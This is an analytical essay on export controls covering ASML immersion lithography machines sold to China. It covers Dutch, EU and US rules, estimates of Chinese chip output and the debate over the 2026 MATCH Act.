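In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) noted that this brought more non-US-made goods under US jurisdiction. The bureau exempted exports from a list of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan, in line with Estevez's 2022 remarks about allies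 with similar controls. The exemption also gave allies a reason to keep their controls, because the bureau could amend the list.

The Dutch then extended their controls to related equipment and software. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), in force from 1 April 2025, added equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by 1 percent or more. Without this change, a Chinese factory that could not buy another machine might have bought upgrades for the ones it had. The amendment also added some tools for measuring overlay and finding defects, and software for designing the photomasks that these machines use.

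The European Commission added immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, which were already on the Dutch list, to the EU's common control list from 15 November 2025, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) records. The older machines, between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, stayed on the Dutch national list. This changed little for ASML, which still applies to the Dutch authorities for licences for both. But it extended the stricter control to all 27 member states without Wassenaar's consent, which the Dutch government had not counted on getting soon in 2023.

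### Are all immersion machines now restricted?

Van Gerven wrote in 2024 that the Netherlands had taken control of export decisions for ASML's "entire line" of immersion machines. That fits the models ASML named in its announcement, from the NXT:1970i upwards, but not all immersion machines, because the Dutch and Japanese lists both stop at 2.40 nm. The Dutch amendment of November 2025 kept that limit and listed nothing above it. A company could therefore design a less precise immersion machine, or bring an old model back into production, and sell it to China without a licence under either list.

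The overlay ceiling is a weak point because nothing in the physics of multi-patterning changes at 2.40 nm. A factory with a machine just above the limit would face only slightly larger errors than one with a machine just below it. The commission's proposal, read broadly, had no overlay test and so would have left no such gap. It would also have stopped sales to factories making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The Dutch government said it wanted to avoid such disruption when it described its 2023 rule as drafted "as precisely as possible".

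A licence requirement also leaves the Dutch government free to approve exports. It can refuse an NXT:1980i to a factory making advanced chips and approve the same model for a factory making older ones, and it has published no rule committing it to either decision. From the start, the trade press expected refusals for the NXT:2000i and later models, so Dutch policy on those models probably comes close to what the commission proposed. For the older models, the Dutch took over a US requirement that had applied only to advanced factories. They extended it to other factories, but that is no reason to assume that they refuse licences for all of those.

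By 2026 some members of Congress wanted to take that discretion away. In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to join Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains. His government was also lobbying against the MATCH Act, a bill to let the United States block more of ASML's sales (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Later that month Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

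## Checking whether the restrictions work, and repairing them

China has not obtained any of ASML's EUV machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count this as a success for the export controls. But they argue that Chinese chipmakers have partly made up for the lack of EUV machines by buying immersion machines in bulk and using them to make chips close to the frontier.

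### How many immersion machines did China buy?

The best sales figures come from an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China's Communist Party. The committee obtained data from ASML and four other toolmakers. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024.

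Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero after the Dutch licence requirement of September 2023, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. So the Dutch rule stopped sales of the machines it covered, but Chinese buyers switched to a model it didn't cover, which can also make 7 nm chips.

Sales have probably slowed since then. China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024 and 24 percent in the first quarter of 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent for 2026. These figures cover everything ASML sells, so they don't show how many immersion machines China bought in 2025 or 2026. China's share also falls whenever customers elsewhere buy more EUV machines.

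### How immersion machines print finer chips

Factories get below the 36 nm limit of a single immersion exposure by multi-patterning, which they do in two main ways.

The simpler way is to print a second set of lines in the gaps of the first, which depends on good overlay.

The other way is self-aligned. The factory prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film over them, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines. Each one leaves two narrow walls behind, so the pattern is twice as fine, and repeating the process makes it four times as fine:

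36 nm → 18 nm → 9 nm

These are theoretical limits, and real factories stay above them. The self-aligned method relies less on overlay and more on deposition and etching tools, so the US restrictions on supplying those tools to advanced factories also make multi-patterning harder.

Each extra exposure takes machine time and can add defects. If each one ruined 1 percent of the remaining dies (the individual chips on a wafer), about 74 percent (0.99³⁰) would survive 30 extra exposures. An EUV machine can print many of the same layers with one exposure each.

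### What do SMIC and Huawei make with them?

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022, well past the 16 nm limit the commission had wanted. It has also been developing a 5 nm process without EUV. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that this process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20 percent of the dies work.

The cost figure is probably per wafer, because it is too low to be the cost of a working die. If 80 percent of TSMC's dies worked, SMIC would get a quarter as many working dies from each wafer, and each would cost nearly six times as much as TSMC's. Huawei might still pay that, since US rules stop it from buying from TSMC.

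Estimates of Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips in 2025 vary widely. The committee cites a US government assessment of no more than 200,000, a press report of 250,000, and another analysis that put the number at 800,000. Fedasiuk and Torres also use the 800,000 figure, but say most of those chips came from wafers that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. So the higher figure is a poor measure of how many SMIC can make. The analysis that produced that figure projected that output would drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if China remained short of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

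By comparison, the committee expected US companies to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as Huawei's best. It also found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020. The controls seem to have limited how many advanced chips China can make much more than the process node it can reach.

### How many chips could the machines make?

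Fedasiuk and Torres estimated what the immersion machines China bought in 2024 could produce:

1. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines that year. About 70 percent, or 90, went to China.
2. Most of these can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, a machine running all year makes 275 × 24 × 365 ≈ 2.4 million passes.
3. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. They estimate that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.
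4. They conclude that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7 nm wafers.

Together, the machines could make about 217 million passes a year, but only if they ran every hour at full speed, without stopping for repairs or waiting for wafers. The result also depends on how many steps need an immersion machine. Many layers of a 7 nm chip are coarse enough for older dry machines, while multi-patterning adds passes to the finest layers. The table shows how much the result changes, with 60 percent as an illustrative running time.

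| Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers a year, running all the time | Wafers a year, running 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.4 million | 3.3 million |
| 80 | 2.7 million | 1.6 million |
| 120 | 1.8 million | 1.1 million |
| 160 | 1.4 million | 0.8 million |

An estimate of one or two million seems safer, because "several million" is plausible only if dry machines handle many of the steps and the immersion machines rarely stop.

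Even that is far more than Huawei needs. A standard wafer fits roughly 80 dies the size of a large AI processor. If only 20 percent worked, each wafer would yield 16 working dies. Huawei's reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, which would take 100,000 wafers, an eighth of the lowest figure in the table. Those dies would make at most 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, because each chip contains two dies. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

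Fedasiuk and Torres are therefore right that China has enough machines for Huawei's target, even on much harsher assumptions than theirs. But by the same arithmetic, a shortage of immersion machines is probably not limiting Huawei. Many of the 90 machines must be making other products, since ASML's main Chinese customers include memory makers and factories that produce older chips. Poor yields and memory shortages are more likely limits. A ban on new immersion machines might therefore do little to reduce China's output of AI chips for some years, especially since Chinese factories already have several hundred of these machines.

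### Who keeps the machines running?

The commission expected export controls to make repairs harder, but ASML still services its machines in China. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies service equipment even in advanced Chinese factories, which US toolmakers may not do without a licence. ASML has full-time staff at factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

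The House committee found that ASML had a repair centre in Beijing and had applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two chipmakers, SwaySure and SiEn. The United States had approved none of the applications the committee saw. ASML could still supply the two chipmakers, because it can send most items from the Netherlands without US permission.

Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without this support. ChinaTalk is less sure. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and the factories could hire them if ASML left. Parts would be harder to replace. Immersion machines periodically need new lasers, which come from ASML's US subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes. A service ban would probably raise costs and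 reduce output at first, and its longer-term effect would depend on how well China could copy the parts.

### Would tighter controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

China's government aimed in 2015 to have domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The House committee judged in October 2025 that China had not yet made a commercially viable machine of either kind. Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier, had reportedly built a prototype deep ultraviolet machine, which SMIC was testing. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

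ASML argues that a stricter ban would help Chinese toolmakers progress faster, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. CSIS raised the same objection in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024). A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on a worse Chinese machine. If it cannot buy from ASML, Chinese toolmakers gain a customer and the experience they need to improve.

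Allied companies would also lose sales. JPMorgan estimated that the controls now before Congress could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the potential loss at up to $9 billion in sales. The House committee expects other customers to make up for much of the loss. It quotes ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, who said that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build their factories elsewhere, which "doesn't change the 2030 picture that much".

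*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, another CSIS paper, answers the substitution argument by pointing out that China set its self-sufficiency targets before the controls. The state was also already funding the effort. The committee counts $52 billion from the first two rounds of China's main chip investment fund, in 2014 and 2019, and doubts that Chinese toolmakers could use much more money. This shows that China would have tried to replace foreign machines anyway, but the controls may still have affected the pace, because money cannot replace customers willing to test new tools.

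Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, and their world share rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent. The controls tightened during those years, but subsidies were also being paid, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed. Most of the gains were outside lithography. The five foreign toolmakers' sales to China rose by 66 percent from 2022 to 2024, reaching $38 billion, although some of this buying was stockpiling.

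The objection is stronger for etching and deposition tools, where ChinaTalk says Chinese products are good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips. In lithography, Chinese factories were still buying most of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

### What the MATCH Act would change

Fedasiuk and Torres want a countrywide presumption of denial for advanced lithography machines, much as the commission did in 2021. They would use technical tests to decide which immersion machines to cover. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, goes further and covers "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines". It has no overlay test, so it would include machines with an overlay above 2.40 nm, which the Dutch and Japanese lists leave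 out.

The bill would require a licence to export these machines anywhere in China and make it policy to refuse one. Existing foreign-owned factories would be exempt. The bill is stricter on "covered facilities", which could not buy any equipment that the United States can bring under its export rules. These facilities include China's advanced chip factories, its toolmakers, and any factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

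The bill gives the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to adopt matching controls:

- Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and factories to restrict.
- Within 90 days, they brief Congress on talks with the allies.
- Within 150 days, Commerce issues the US rules, and the two departments certify whether each ally has adopted equivalent ones.
- The departments can extend the deadline for certification once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.

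If talks fail and an ally still does not act, Commerce must apply US controls to that country's equipment. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine that contains even one US part or a chip made with US technology, which covers practically every modern machine.

The Senate bill treats servicing almost as strictly as sales. It defines servicing to include installation, repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. Companies would need a licence to service equipment at covered facilities, and the policy would again be to refuse it. The bill's definition of countrywide controls also mentions servicing, so read literally, it would stop ASML from maintaining immersion machines at Chinese-owned factories that make only older chips. ChinaTalk found that the House version is the same in substance, including on servicing, but puts more emphasis on compelling allies, while the Senate version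 puts more on "positive incentives".

### The argument over the bill

The sponsors want to close two kinds of gap, according to Senator Kim's office. Companies named in the restrictions can still buy through subsidiaries and front companies, and allies' rules differ. The House committee's data support the second point. In 2024, ASML sold $2.98 billion of goods to Chinese companies already on US restricted lists and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, while the three big US toolmakers together sold $786 million.

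ChinaTalk adds that a law would be harder to bargain away than a Commerce Department rule. The Trump administration had not substantively tightened the equipment controls since taking office, and it was negotiating with China on other matters.

Opponents object mostly to how the United States would get other countries to comply. Members of the Dutch parliament have backed their government's opposition to the bill, and some have called for European measures to protect companies such as ASML. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies should agree on export controls through consultation, and that no country should impose them on the others. The bill would also affect Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Beijing called the planned restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026).

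The allies' anger has a precedent. In 1982, the Reagan administration ordered US companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan dropped the sanctions within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to fail this way, because the United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill gives them more time. But the Dutch government, which replaced one US requirement with its own in September 2024, may be less willing to do so again under an explicit threat.

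The White House also opposed the bill, along with two others on AI chips, Semafor reported in August 2026. But in November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 5 December it had not held the final vote on this one.

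The negotiators had softened the servicing rules by then. Faisal said they had replaced an outright ban with a requirement for US permission. The Senate's April text already required a licence, but it set a policy of refusing every application. If the final law drops that policy, ASML could keep servicing restricted machines in China with US officials' approval.
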